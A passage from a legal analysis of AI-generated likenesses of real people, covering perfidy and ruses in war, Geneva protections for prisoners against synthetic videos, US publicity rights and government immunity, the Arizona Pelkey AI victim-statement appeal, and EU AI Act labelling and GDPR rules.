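Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, allows armies to deceive each other with ruses of war, which include camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. It forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means exploiting the enemy's trust in the protections of the law of armed conflict. The standard example is a soldier who raises a white flag and then opens fire. If this happened often, soldiers would be afraid to accept a surrender, and those who really wanted to give up would die.

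CCDCOE's *Perfidy and ruses of war*, a guide from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, divides perfidy into four elements. A deception is perfidious only if it meets all of them:

1. It concerns a protection that the law of armed conflict specifically provides, such as the protection of people who surrender.
2. It invites the enemy to believe that he is entitled to that protection or must grant it.
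3. The deceiver intentionally betrays that belief.
4. Somebody on the enemy side dies or suffers injury as a result.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thinks capturing an enemy is enough for the fourth element, but the United States disagrees. The statute of the International Criminal Court is closer to the US view, since it punishes treacherous killing and wounding but not treacherous capture, as Case Matrix Network explains. The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026) adds that Israel, which like the United States never joined the protocol, also disputes how much harm the ban requires.

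The order in the 2022 Zelensky video was probably a lawful ruse. Soldiers who obeyed it would have done so because he was their commander-in-chief, not because they thought the law obliged them to spare anyone. The Tallinn Manual, a non-binding guide to the law of cyber operations, lists fake orders attributed to an enemy commander as an example of a permissible ruse. Völkerrechtsblog's *The new era of disinformation wars* applies this to a deepfaked order to retreat and finds it would most likely be lawful.

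The Express Tribune's opinion article *Deepfakes and the changing face of war* calls it clear perfidy when a fake commander orders troops to surrender and so leads them into an ambush. Whether it is perfidy depends on what the fake commander promises. If the soldiers merely abandon their trench and come under fire on the road, a false order has tricked them, which is cruel but probably lawful. If they are promised safety as prisoners and the enemy shoots them as they come forward with their hands up, it is perfidy, because the enemy has betrayed their trust in a legal protection. Shooting them would be a crime even without the video, because the law forbids killing soldiers who have surrendered.

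The same technique could be perfidy if the script were different. In the Lieber Institute's *"Deepfakes" and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), Eric Talbot Jensen and Summer Crocket imagine a fake video in which a country's own defence chief announces that the enemy has surrendered, that its troops will arrive within the hour, and that nobody must appear hostile. The defenders hold their fire, and the arriving troops attack them. This is perfidy because the defenders relied on the rule that protects people who surrender.

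A false armistice is harder to classify. *Treachery and Perfidy*, a US Army training text, cites an older field manual that treated a false broadcast of an armistice as treacherous, and explains that the American view of treachery covers breaches of moral as well as legal obligation. The CCDCOE guide rejects moral obligation as a basis, so a lawyer who followed it could call the broadcast a ruse, unless it led the enemy to think that particular people had a legal right to protection. *Toward Clarifying the Gap Between Prohibited Perfidy and Ruses* argues that the current law fails in its purpose of stopping people from abusing the protections it gives.

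The Zelensky video would not have counted as perfidy whatever its script had said, because there is no sign that anyone died or was captured by Russian forces through believing it. In *The Case for Attempted Perfidy*, Corn (2023) proposes extending the law to attempts to make it a better deterrent. His proposal suits synthetic likenesses, since a maker whose first fake fails can try again the next day at almost no cost.

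The fake lawmakers addressed the public, so the ban on perfidy hardly applies. Other rules require armies to take constant care to spare civilians and forbid threats of violence made mainly to terrorise them. Jensen and Crocket think that a fake warning of nuclear attack, released to cause panic, could break these rules. A Völkerrechtsblog article doubts this. Under the Tallinn Manual, a false Twitter alarm about a deadly disease is neither an attack nor a threat of one. By that reasoning the fake nuclear warning would also be lawful, a result the article considers inadequate. A fake politician's call for peace talks is much milder than either false warning.

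The rules on ruses and perfidy protect the people who receive a message and do not require the consent of the person shown in it. If an army lawfully fakes an order from an enemy general, he has no claim under these rules over the use of his face and voice. He can appear in public and deny the message, as Zelensky did. By the same reasoning, the Russian flag videos are lawful towards Ukraine, because false information about troop locations is an ordinary ruse.

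### Synthetic videos of prisoners

A prisoner of war cannot hold a press conference to deny a fake, but the law protects prisoners much better than it protects presidents. Article 13 of the Third Geneva Convention of 1949 requires the state holding them to protect them against "insults and public curiosity". Mahnad (2022), a senior legal adviser at the ICRC, explains its reading of those words in *Shielding prisoners of war from public curiosity*. Any material that identifies an individual prisoner presumably exposes that person to public curiosity, even if the material is friendly, so the captor may not publish it.

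The ban applies even if the prisoner agrees, because a prisoner's wellbeing depends entirely on the enemy and the convention does not let prisoners give up their rights. A flat ban like this would have suited Levy Armstrong's case.

The ICRC allows exceptions. A captor may identify a prisoner when the public interest requires it, for instance because he is very senior or wanted for prosecution, or when being identified is vital to the prisoner himself, for instance because he has gone missing. The material must still respect his dignity. Publishing humiliating pictures requires a compelling reason, such as exposing a war crime, and the pictures must hide the identity of the people in them.

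A captor could publish a realistic video in which a captured pilot, identified by name, appears to praise her guards and ask her country to stop fighting, though she never said any of it. In *POWs in the Age of the Internet*, Kallberg, Arnold and colleagues describe how interrogators could collect the footage needed to make such a video by asking a prisoner about trivial matters day after day while secretly recording. In 2022, Kallberg and colleagues thought 15 minutes of footage was enough.

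Viewers of the video see the pilot's face and learn that she is a captive, so it exposes her even if the captor argues that the speech is artificial. Mahnad points out that released prisoners can face violence from people at home who doubt their loyalty, and a false speech could put her in that danger as easily as a forced one. The exception for missing prisoners would not help the captor, because a synthetic video does not prove that she is alive. Kallberg and colleagues find it hard to imagine a public release of such a deepfake that would not implicate the prohibition. They also expect the damage to last longer than it would for a politician, because reporters can ask a politician whether the video is real.

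Not all governments and scholars treat the ICRC's reading as final. VanLandingham (2023) treats the committee as one interpretative source. The UK government developed its own practical guidance with the British Red Cross, *'Public curiosity' in the 1949 Geneva Conventions*. The American law-of-war manual, as quoted by Kallberg and colleagues, prohibits displaying prisoners "in a humiliating fashion". Under that wording, a captor could argue that a synthetic clip of a prisoner quietly eating dinner is allowed because it isn't humiliating, but the ICRC's presumption would still forbid it. The pilot's false speech should fail both tests because it makes her look disloyal.

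The law is less clear about fakes that the public never sees. An interrogator might show a prisoner a fake video of a comrade confessing, or of the prisoner's president surrendering. Article 17 of the convention forbids torture and any other form of coercion to obtain information, but countries differ on whether lying is coercive. American police, for example, may lie to suspects. Kallberg and colleagues think one could argue that repeated use of deepfakes amounts to coercion, but they conclude that there is no clear answer yet.

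Article 13 protects only people whom the enemy holds, which leaves gaps in the Ukrainian cases. A real Ukrainian soldier who is still at the front is not a prisoner, so he cannot rely on it if a fake shows him surrendering. The men in the Pokrovsk videos, if they are invented, have no rights to infringe. The protection does extend to dead combatants in enemy hands, so Russia would probably breach it if it held a Ukrainian soldier's body and faked him praising Moscow. South Korea's recreations of its own dead fall outside the rule.

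Genuine pictures can also break the rule. Ukraine's government has published images of real Russian prisoners. The Logic's *Where Ukraine's social media strategy collides with the Geneva Conventions* questions this practice. States bear the main duty, but the ICRC also asks news organisations to show restraint. Its advice, which 10TV quotes, includes blurring faces and altering voices, so editing a recording can sometimes make a prisoner safer.

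A prisoner can do little to enforce any of this from a camp. The ICRC has the right to visit and can raise violations with the captor, and the prisoner's family can press its own government or ask platforms to take the video down. Kallberg and colleagues note that the exposure of prisoners in the Second World War led to a war crimes conviction and a prison term, but the trial came only after the war.

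## American law when the government is the user

An American whose face or voice appears in a government video without their consent needs both a law that forbids the use and a law that lets them sue the government. Since 2024, several states have passed laws forbidding such use. Congress and the states have done far less to allow suits against the government, so most claims against a public body would fail.

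### What the state laws protect

The right of publicity mainly concerns advertising. Newer laws go further and cover digital replicas, the legal term for highly realistic computer-made versions of a real person's face or voice.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a person's voice, whether a recording contains the real voice or a simulation. It defines a voice as a sound readily identifiable with a particular individual. Tennessee's earlier law required a claimant to show that somebody had used their likeness for advertising or fundraising. A publisher is now liable for making a voice available to the public while knowing that the person had not authorised it, which would cover a voice clone in a non-commercial message. The right lasts at least ten years after death, then ends if the heirs go two years without using it commercially. The act exempts news, public affairs,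 comment, satire and parody, as far as the First Amendment protects them.

AB 2602, one of two laws California passed in 2024, deals with contracts, so it has no term after death and no exception for news. It covers clauses that let the other party use a digital replica in place of work the person would have done in person. Such a clause is unenforceable for a new performance if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and neither a lawyer nor a union negotiated the point for the person. The Pentagon's talent release, which lets the government simulate a signer's voice for any purpose forever, is the sort of contract the legislators had in mind. But AB 2602 is part of the state's labour code, which California courts generally apply only to private employers unless it names public ones, and a state has little power over the federal government's agreements with its own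 personnel.

AB 1836 protects the likeness of a "deceased personality" for 70 years after death. The term covers anyone whose likeness had commercial value when they died or because of their death, so a soldier who became famous by dying might qualify, but one whom the public never heard of probably would not. Anyone who puts a digital replica of a deceased personality in an expressive film or recording without the heirs' consent owes the heirs at least $10,000. The law exempts news, satire and documentary portrayals, but a documentary loses the exemption if its maker intends viewers to believe it is an authentic recording and they believe it.

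New York's Civil Rights Law protects living people only against use in advertising and trade, but it gives heirs a right that lasts 40 years if the person was living in New York when they died. In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that strengthened the rules on digital replicas and brought the definition close to California's. Those rules protect performers, so the family of a dead soldier would have to rely on the section about commercial use. That section exempts news, satire, and works of political or educational value, and a public agency would readily cite the last of these exemptions. A separate New York law requires advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers", but it covers only invented figures whom viewers would not recognise as a real performer.

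### The NO FAKES bill

The *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would create the first federal right of this kind. Its sponsors introduced it in both chambers on 20 May 2026 (Cole and Borchard, *Proposed Federal Act Would Protect Individuals Against AI-Generated Fakes*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, 2026). Three Republican senators who voted for it, Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt, had First Amendment concerns, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*. The last action BillTrack50 (2026) records is the bill's placement on the Senate calendar on 24 June. Neither chamber is known to have passed it by early December, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the term ends in January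 2027.

The committee replaced the bill's original text with an amended version, so some details may have changed. As introduced, the bill covers any newly created, highly realistic replica that is readily identifiable as a particular person, living or dead. It does not require the person to be a performer or the replica to advertise anything. The definition also includes a real recording if somebody has materially altered "the fundamental character of the performance or appearance". A lip-synced interview would clearly qualify. Adding tears to a photograph of an arrest probably would too, though a defendant could argue that the image still shows the same arrest.

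Under the bill, a licence from a living adult would have to be in writing, include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and last no more than ten years. The bill exempts news and public affairs programmes in which the replica is relevant to the subject, as well as satire, parody, commentary and biographical works. The biographical exemption does not apply if the replica creates the false impression that the person really took part.

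After death the right would last ten years. The heirs could renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years, but only by showing that they had made active, authorised public use of the likeness in the two years before the right expired. A film star's estate will easily meet this condition, but the parents of a dead soldier may want nobody to use his face, and the bill would then not let them renew their right to prevent it. If this rule had applied to the South Korean pilot Park In-cheol, his mother's right would have expired in 2017, six years before the ministry recreated him, unless she had put his likeness to public use.

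### Whether a government counts as a "person"

None of these state statutes expressly makes a government body liable. Tennessee's definition of "person" includes firms, schools, churches and political parties, but it does not mention the state or its agencies. New York's law on the likenesses of living people applies to a "person, firm or corporation".

A government lawyer can rely on a long-standing presumption that "person" in a statute does not include the sovereign. The Supreme Court applied it in *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019), a patent case. Congress can override the presumption by plainly including the government. In *Department of Agriculture v. Kirtz* (2024), the Court let a man sue a federal lender over his credit report because the credit-reporting statute defined "person" to include any government agency.

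The NO FAKES bill makes "any individual or entity" liable. An agency is an entity in ordinary English, but the introduced text does not define the word, and courts resolve ambiguity about immunity in the government's favour. As introduced, the bill would therefore probably not protect people against the government. Adding a sentence that defines "entity" to include federal, state and local governments would remove the doubt about the federal government.

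### A veteran made to praise a war

In a hypothetical case, Tom Reyes, a retired Army medic in Tennessee, opposes a new war. A Pentagon account posts a video in which he praises it and says he would go himself if he were younger. Pentagon staff made the video from an interview he gave before retiring, cloning his voice and lip-syncing the footage to a new script. No caption mentions AI. Reyes is easy to identify, and friends from his old unit have stopped speaking to him.

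He would have a strong case against a private company for misusing his voice and a reasonable one for defamation. But sovereign immunity bars any claim against the United States that Congress has not clearly allowed.

The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 is the obvious source of permission to sue. It lets people claim money for wrongs federal employees commit while doing their jobs, if a private person would be liable in the same circumstances. Reyes therefore does not have to show that "person" in a state's likeness law includes the Pentagon. He must first file a claim with the agency within two years, and he can sue if the agency rejects it or fails to decide within six months. A judge will hear the case without a jury and cannot award punitive damages or order the Pentagon to delete the video.

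The act generally applies the law of the place where the employees acted wrongfully. For a video made at the Pentagon, that is Virginia law. Virginia's likeness statute covers advertising and trade, while Tennessee's law protects the voice more broadly. Virginia's rules for cases that cross state lines might lead a court to apply Tennessee law, but Reyes cannot count on it.

A defamation claim against the federal government fails because the Federal Tort Claims Act preserves the government's immunity for any claim "arising out of" libel, slander, misrepresentation or deceit. The act does not list misuse of a likeness, so that claim may survive, and federal courts have allowed some privacy claims under the act, including one over letters that the CIA secretly opened. But judges look at the substance of a complaint, not its title. Several have dismissed "false light" claims against agencies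 because the harm came from a false statement about the person, which made them libel claims in substance.

Reyes should therefore complain that the Pentagon took something of his, which would be true even if every viewer had known the video was fake. This complaint improves his chances of getting into court but reduces what he can win, because what the Pentagon took is worth roughly the fee a little-known veteran would charge for an advertisement. The loss of his friends and reputation matters most to him, but that harm depends on the false statement.

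The act also excludes decisions that involve policy judgment, and the Justice Department would say that choosing how to promote a war is such a decision. Reyes has a good answer, because employees have no discretion to break a specific rule, and Pentagon rules forbid staff to alter official imagery in this way. The *Feres* doctrine, named after a 1950 Supreme Court decision, bars troops from suing over injuries connected with their service, but Reyes can probably avoid it because he is retired and the video that injured him is new.

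Reyes might instead sue the official who approved the script. Under the Westfall Act of 1988, the attorney general can certify that the official was doing their job. The United States then replaces the official as the defendant, and the claim falls under the Tort Claims Act, with all its exclusions. In *Wuterich v. Murtha* (2009), a Marine sergeant had sued a congressman for defamation over remarks about the killing of civilians at Haditha in Iraq. A federal appeals court held that the congressman had spoken within the scope of his job. It ordered the substitution and the dismissal of the suit, since the government is immune from libel claims. Reyes can challenge the certification, but he would struggle to show that approving a script for an official account was outside the official's job, so his suit against the official would fail.

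Under the NO FAKES bill, a press officer who knowingly posted an unauthorised replica could face a personal claim, even if the bill left the government's own immunity intact. The Westfall Act does not protect officials from claims under a federal statute that authorises suits against individuals, and the bill would make "any individual" liable. A court might still find that the officer had some other immunity.

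The Privacy Act of 1974 does waive immunity, but only for violations of its rules on records that agencies retrieve by a person's name or another identifier. If staff pulled Reyes's interview from a personnel file and published it without his written consent, he may have a claim over the disclosure. If they found it on a public website, he probably has no claim. The invented speech is not a record that anyone disclosed. Reyes would also have to prove that the agency acted intentionally or wilfully and that he lost money. In *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), the Supreme Court held that the act does not compensate people for mental distress.

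The Privacy Act protects only living people. It also does not cover the president's immediate office, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Wilson v. Libby* (2008), so it would not have given Nekima Levy Armstrong a claim against the White House over her altered photograph, or Brady Tkachuk a claim over the quotation invented for him.

The best federal claim for a person whose likeness the government uses may come from trademark law. The Lanham Act forbids anyone to mislead people about whether a person has approved goods, services or commercial activities. Performers have long used it against false endorsements, and the singer Tom Waits won such a claim in 1992 over a voice imitator in a snack advertisement. Congress has clearly waived the government's immunity from these claims, stating that the United States and its agencies "shall not be immune from suit" under the act.

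But the false approval has to concern goods or services. If the video ends by telling viewers to enlist and giving the address of a recruiting office, Reyes can argue that recruitment is a service, and some courts have accepted that even political organising counts as one. If the video only praises the war, the claim probably fails, because the Pentagon isn't offering viewers anything. His claim would also be stronger if his name had some commercial value, for example because he gives paid talks about military medicine. The claim to damages is therefore strongest for a well-known veteran in a recruiting advertisement and weakest for a private citizen whose face the government uses for a political argument.

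He could ask a court to order the video deleted under the Administrative Procedure Act, which waives the government's immunity for claims that do not seek money. He would need to name a law or binding rule that the Pentagon had broken. He could cite the ban on altered imagery, but courts often treat such instructions as internal rules that outsiders cannot enforce. Courts may also doubt that posting a video is a final decision they can review under the act.

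Reyes has a better chance if a contractor made the video. The Tort Claims Act does not treat contractors as government employees, so he can sue the firm under state law. The firm will say that it shares the government's immunity because it did what the Pentagon hired it to do. The Supreme Court considered that defence in *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016), another case about military recruiting. The Navy had hired an advertising agency to text young people who had agreed to receive messages, but a subcontractor also texted people who had not agreed, including a 40-year-old man. The Court refused the agency immunity because a contractor cannot claim it after breaking federal law and ignoring the government's instructions. A firm that wrongly told the Pentagon it had Reyes's consent would be in a similar position, while a firm that followed a written order to clone him without asking would have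 a better defence.

An artist who portrays a soldier has a clearer remedy against the federal government than the soldier does. Congress has waived the government's immunity for copyright infringement but has passed no equivalent waiver for the use of a person's likeness. Frank Gaylord, who made the steel soldiers of the Korean War Veterans Memorial in Washington, eventually won about $685,000 after the Postal Service put a photograph of them on a stamp without his permission.

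### If a state agency posts the video

Suppose instead that a state veterans' department publishes the video of Reyes. Federal courts generally cannot hear a damages claim against a state that has not consented, and each state decides which claims it can be held liable for in its own courts. California, for example, makes public bodies liable only where a statute provides for it, and separately protects them from claims over an employee's misrepresentation. California's right of publicity would apply to the department only if a court read "person" to include it, and courts usually presume that the word does not cover the government.

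The Lanham Act is less useful against a state than against the federal government. Congress tried to remove the states' immunity too, but in *College Savings Bank v. Florida Prepaid* (1999) the Supreme Court held that Congress had no power to do so for a false advertising claim. Reyes might still get a federal court to order a state official to stop an ongoing violation. That could get the video removed, but he would not receive any money.

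A civil rights suit can reach a state official personally, but it requires the violation of a federal right, which *Paul v. Davis* (1976) makes harder to show. Police in Louisville had sent shopkeepers a flyer with the name and photograph of a man they called an active shoplifter, although no court had convicted him. The Supreme Court held that damage to his reputation alone did not violate the Constitution. A city does not share the state's constitutional immunity in federal court, so the Lanham claim could proceed if a city tourism office used Reyes's likeness in an advertisement for its veterans' festival.

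### Laws on the names of dead soldiers

Several states, including Arizona, Florida, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Texas, passed laws during the Iraq war that restrict the commercial use of soldiers' names and pictures. Arizona's law makes it a crime to use a dead soldier's name or picture to advertise or sell goods without the family's consent, and lets the family sue. Florida added a civil penalty of up to $1,000 for each unauthorised commercial use of a service member's name or likeness.

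Arizona legislators passed their law largely because of Dan Frazier, a Flagstaff man who sold T-shirts that combined the slogan "Bush Lied, They Died" with the names of Americans killed in Iraq. Some parents were furious that their sons' names were being used to oppose the war. Frazier went to federal court before anyone prosecuted him. In *Frazier v. Boomsma*, Judge Neil Wake temporarily barred officials from enforcing the law against the shirts in 2007 and made the order permanent in 2008. He held that the shirts were political speech and were still protected even though Frazier sold them.

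The parents' grievance was close to the one a synthetic endorsement creates, since Frazier had used the dead to support a cause they might have rejected. But he invented nothing about the men, who had died in Iraq and whose names were public, and readers could see that the slogan was his. An AI video of a dead soldier speaking the slogan would falsely attribute it to him. A private maker could still claim some constitutional protection, because in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to treat all false statements as unprotected. A narrow law against realistic fakes of dead soldiers would have a better chance of being upheld than Arizona's did.

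A public agency could not use Frazier's defence, because the First Amendment protects people from the government and gives an agency no right to attribute invented statements to a dead man. But the agency would rarely need that defence, because Arizona's law concerns the sale of goods, and an official video that calls for support for a war sells none. The state can prosecute a shopkeeper for selling mugs with a dead sergeant's face on them, but the law does not stop a government from making a video in which the sergeant endorses the deployment in which he died.

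### The AI statement of Chris Pelkey

An Arizona court has considered the use of a dead veteran's AI likeness in an official proceeding. Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Chris Pelkey, a 37-year-old Army veteran, in a road-rage confrontation in 2021, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. At the sentencing hearing in May 2025, Pelkey's family played an AI video of him speaking as part of their victim impact statement, in which relatives tell the judge how a crime has affected them.

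No state body made the video. CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video* reported that Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the script and had the idea after struggling to work out what he would say. NPR's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him* reported that ten people spoke for Pelkey and the video came last. It opened with the figure explaining that it was an AI recreation of Pelkey, and it included some genuine footage. The figure told Horcasitas that they could have been friends in another life and that it believed in forgiveness.

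Judge Todd Lang said, "I loved that AI," and that the forgiveness felt genuine and matched what he had heard about Pelkey's character. He also said he had not heard Pelkey ask for the maximum sentence. He then imposed ten and a half years, the most the law allowed in the case. Prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026).

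On 30 September 2026 three judges of the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. Horcasitas's lawyers had not objected to the video at the hearing, so he had to show fundamental error, a demanding standard. He argued that a lifelike recreation gave imagined statements an authority they did not deserve.

The state and the family, who had their own lawyer on appeal, both defended the video. They argued that it was clearly the sister's work and no different from other videos that families show at such hearings, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026). The state added that the siblings had been close and that the script reflected what Wales believed her brother would have said. The script also fitted a statement that Pelkey had written, which his brother read in court.

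The judges compared the video with photographs from *State v. Rose*, a case about the 2007 murder of a police officer. The sentencing court had seen pictures of the officer's children at his grave, which the Arizona Supreme Court thought came close to the limit. The judges wrote that the AI video "crossed that line". *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026) quotes their explanation that the grave photographs recorded a real moment, whereas the video did "not reflect actual events". It presented Pelkey's thoughts as his sister imagined them. When a relative says "I believe he would forgive you", the judge can still question whether she is right, but the video, in the court's words, "erases the interpretive distance" between the sister's belief and Pelkey's voice.

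The video had disclosed that it was AI-generated, but the figure in it had also called itself "a true representation" of Pelkey. The judges wrote, "No disclaimer could cure that error." Lang had been told in the notice how the family made the picture and sound, yet he still spoke of Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" as if he had heard it from Pelkey. Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair*, points out that the judges did not object to the genuine footage.

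The appeals court had weaker support for its conclusion that the video affected the sentence. The figure in the video offered forgiveness, which would not obviously lengthen a sentence. Lang may have felt the loss of such a generous man more keenly, or he may have settled on ten and a half years before the video began. Wales told Gault that Lang talked for about half an hour and mentioned the video once, although the passages in the opinion show him returning to it. The court conceded that the record does not show exactly how the video affected his decision, but it had "no question" that the video played a part. It seems fair to make the state bear that uncertainty when a judge praises unreliable material from the bench and then imposes a longer sentence than prosecutors wanted.

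The reasoning applies readily to official recreations of dead soldiers. The court found that the words were not Pelkey's even though close relatives had consented and shaped the script with affection, and the audience knew that AI was used.

But the ruling gives no rights to the dead or their families. It protects a defendant's right to a fair sentencing, and it binds only courts in Arizona. If the Pentagon made a video of a dead sergeant praising a war, his parents could not use the ruling and would again have to rely on the Tort Claims Act. The ruling would matter if prosecutors themselves showed a judge or jury a synthetic likeness of a victim, but again only the defendant, not the victim's family, could object.

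As of October, the court had not set a date for the new hearing, which Lang is expected to conduct. Wales told Gault that she is prepared to read her brother's script herself.

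## European rules on labelling, personal data and military use

The European Union's AI Act, the bloc's general law on artificial intelligence, regulates deepfakes mainly through disclosure. Article 50 requires people and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes, including public authorities, to disclose that the content is artificially generated or manipulated. It does not require the consent of the person shown. Europeans seeking a consent requirement have to turn to data-protection law or to national rules, such as those proposed in a bill before the Danish parliament.

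### Who must mark and who must disclose

Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* divides Article 50 into four duties. One covers AI systems that interact with people, such as chatbots, and another covers emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. The remaining two apply to synthetic likenesses:

- Providers, who develop an AI tool and put it on the market, must mark its output in a form that software can read.
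- Deployers, who use the tool in their work, must disclose that a deepfake is artificial.

The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or AI-manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. The altered image of Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears would meet that definition. So would a fake scene of a soldier raising a flag in a real Ukrainian town, even if the soldier was invented. An invented soldier in front of a plain wall may not be a deepfake, since he resembles no real person.

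The definition of a deployer expressly includes public authorities, so a ministry has the same duty as an advertiser. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists an August 2030 deadline for certain high-risk systems that public authorities use, but the Act gives authorities no extra time for deepfakes. They must tell people clearly that an item is a deepfake, at the latest when people first see or hear it, so a watermark that only software can read is not enough, though it may satisfy the provider's duty.

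The exceptions to the disclosure duty are narrow. If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, the deployer must still disclose it, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work, for example in a film's opening titles. A European government that published an altered arrest photograph would still have to disclose the alteration, even if it called the image a meme.

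Deployers need not disclose anything where the law authorises the use to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. Police might rely on this exemption to send a suspect a faked voice message, but a press office publicising an arrest that has already happened could not.

Usercentrics' *EU AI Act* describes a further exemption for "AI-assisted content" that a person reviews before publication. The Act applies that exemption only to text, so a press officer who reviews a synthetic video must still disclose that it is synthetic.

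### Dates, code and penalties

These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had just postponed the rules on high-risk systems, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the law did not change the substance of the transparency duties. It did give providers of tools already on the market before 2 August until 2 December to begin marking their output, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

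The European Commission announced the final code on 10 June in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Independent experts drew up the code, according to Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). It generally asks providers to use several layers of machine-readable marking, such as metadata and a watermark. The code is voluntary, but a ministry that ignores it must still obey Article 50. Faegre Drinker expects national regulators to rely mainly on the guidelines the Commission published on 20 July.

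Fines for breaking the transparency rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. That threat is weaker against a ministry, which has no turnover, and each member state decides whether and how much its regulator may fine public bodies. Anyone can complain to the regulator, including the person in the video, but the Act does not entitle that person to compensation.

### The military exclusion

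The Act does not apply to AI systems in so far as they are supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of who uses them. A recital adds that a civilian tool falls outside the Act when it is used for a military purpose, and that a military tool falls within it when it is used for a civilian one.

In the earlier example, a lip-synced image of Marta Lind, an invented retired rescue pilot, urged young people to enlist. If she lived in an EU country and its defence ministry made the video with a commercial tool, the company selling the tool would have to build in the marking, because it sells the tool to everybody. It is harder to say whether the ministry would have to tell viewers that Lind never gave the speech.

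The ministry could argue that recruitment serves only a defence purpose, because an army cannot defend anything without soldiers. Its lawyers might cite *Dory* (2003), in which the EU's Court of Justice treated Germany's choice of compulsory military service for men as a matter of military organisation that EU law did not govern.

Lind's lawyers would cite *Kreil* (2000) in reply. The court applied EU equality law to the German army's refusal to hire a woman to maintain weapons electronics, so hiring soldiers is not automatically beyond the reach of EU law. The recital also bases the exclusion partly on the international law that governs the use of lethal force. That law has little bearing on a job advertisement the ministry aims at civilians at home, in competition with other employers.

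Lind has the better argument, and the ministry should add the notice. But neither case interpreted the AI Act, which has its own wording for the exclusion, and no court is known to have decided whether "exclusively" military purposes include persuading the public to join. Even if Lind won, the ministry could keep her face in the video and add a line saying that AI produced the speech.

In a second invented case, the ministry's intelligence branch fakes a video in which an enemy general orders his troops to withdraw, and spreads it on channels his soldiers read. The Act almost certainly does not require a label here, because the purpose is purely military. The deception would probably be a lawful ruse, and a label would defeat it.

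If the branch used an ordinary commercial tool, the output would probably carry a watermark that the enemy could read. A supplier could avoid this by building an unmarked version solely for the armed forces, which would fall outside the Act. If the ministry also reposted the video on its own account to encourage citizens at home, the purpose would no longer be exclusively military. The ministry could argue that morale is part of defence, but that reasoning would exempt almost any wartime message to the public.

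### Personal data of the living

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers any information about an identifiable living person. Footage of Lind is her personal data, and so is the false video, because information about a person does not have to be true to count as personal data.

The Mexican announcers wanted the law to treat voices as biometric data. European law already protects a recorded voice as ordinary personal data, but applies its stricter rules on biometric data only to technical processing that uniquely identifies a person. Someone who clones a voice to imitate a person is probably not using it to identify them, so the stricter rules may not apply.

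The GDPR requires an organisation to have a legal ground for using personal data, and consent is one of several. Consent must be specific and freely given. Under the regulation's recitals, it is unlikely to be freely given where there is a clear imbalance between the person and a public authority. This is especially relevant to a private whose commander hands him a release form. People can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. The organisation must then stop relying on that consent, though its earlier use of the data remains lawful.

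A ministry may prefer to rely on a contract or on its public tasks, which leaves the person with no consent to withdraw. Even then, it generally may not use data collected for one purpose for an incompatible one, and Lind made her film to teach boating safety. She could also object that the speech is inaccurate data about her, ask the ministry to erase it, and complain to the data-protection authority, which can order the ministry to stop. She could also sue for compensation for distress, which the American Privacy Act does not allow.

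These rights may still apply even if a court decides that the AI Act does not cover the recruitment video. The GDPR excludes activities outside the scope of EU law, such as protecting national security, but it does not exclude all military activity. The Court of Justice interpreted this exclusion narrowly in a 2021 case about Latvian drivers' penalty points. The exclusion would probably cover the fake order to enemy troops but not a video made to attract applicants, so Lind's best claim may concern the reuse of her footage rather than the missing label.

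Albania is not in the EU, but its data-protection law, Law 124/2024, closely follows the GDPR. Both limit the purposes for which organisations may use personal data and let people withdraw consent. Anila Bisha could therefore argue that recordings made for a help desk could not be reused for a cabinet minister. She could still argue this if the government relied on her contract instead of her consent. She could also take the argument to Albania's data-protection commissioner without waiting for a court.

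The AI Act would have helped her less. It can apply to users outside the EU when people inside the EU receive the output, as happened with Diella's talk in Berlin. But the talk was in October 2025, ten months before Article 50 applied, and the government had already said publicly that Diella was software.

### No general protection for the dead

The GDPR does not apply to the dead, although member states may make their own rules. Denmark protects personal data for ten years after death. If a European ministry recreated a pilot who died long ago, as South Korea's did with Major Park, his mother could not use the GDPR on his behalf.

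A relative who also appears in a synthetic video has a separate claim. The South Korean marines' video of Lance Corporal Moon asleep in his father's arms used the father's face too. Under European rules, the father could have objected to the use of his own face, but he could not have objected if the video had shown only his son.

### Denmark's bill

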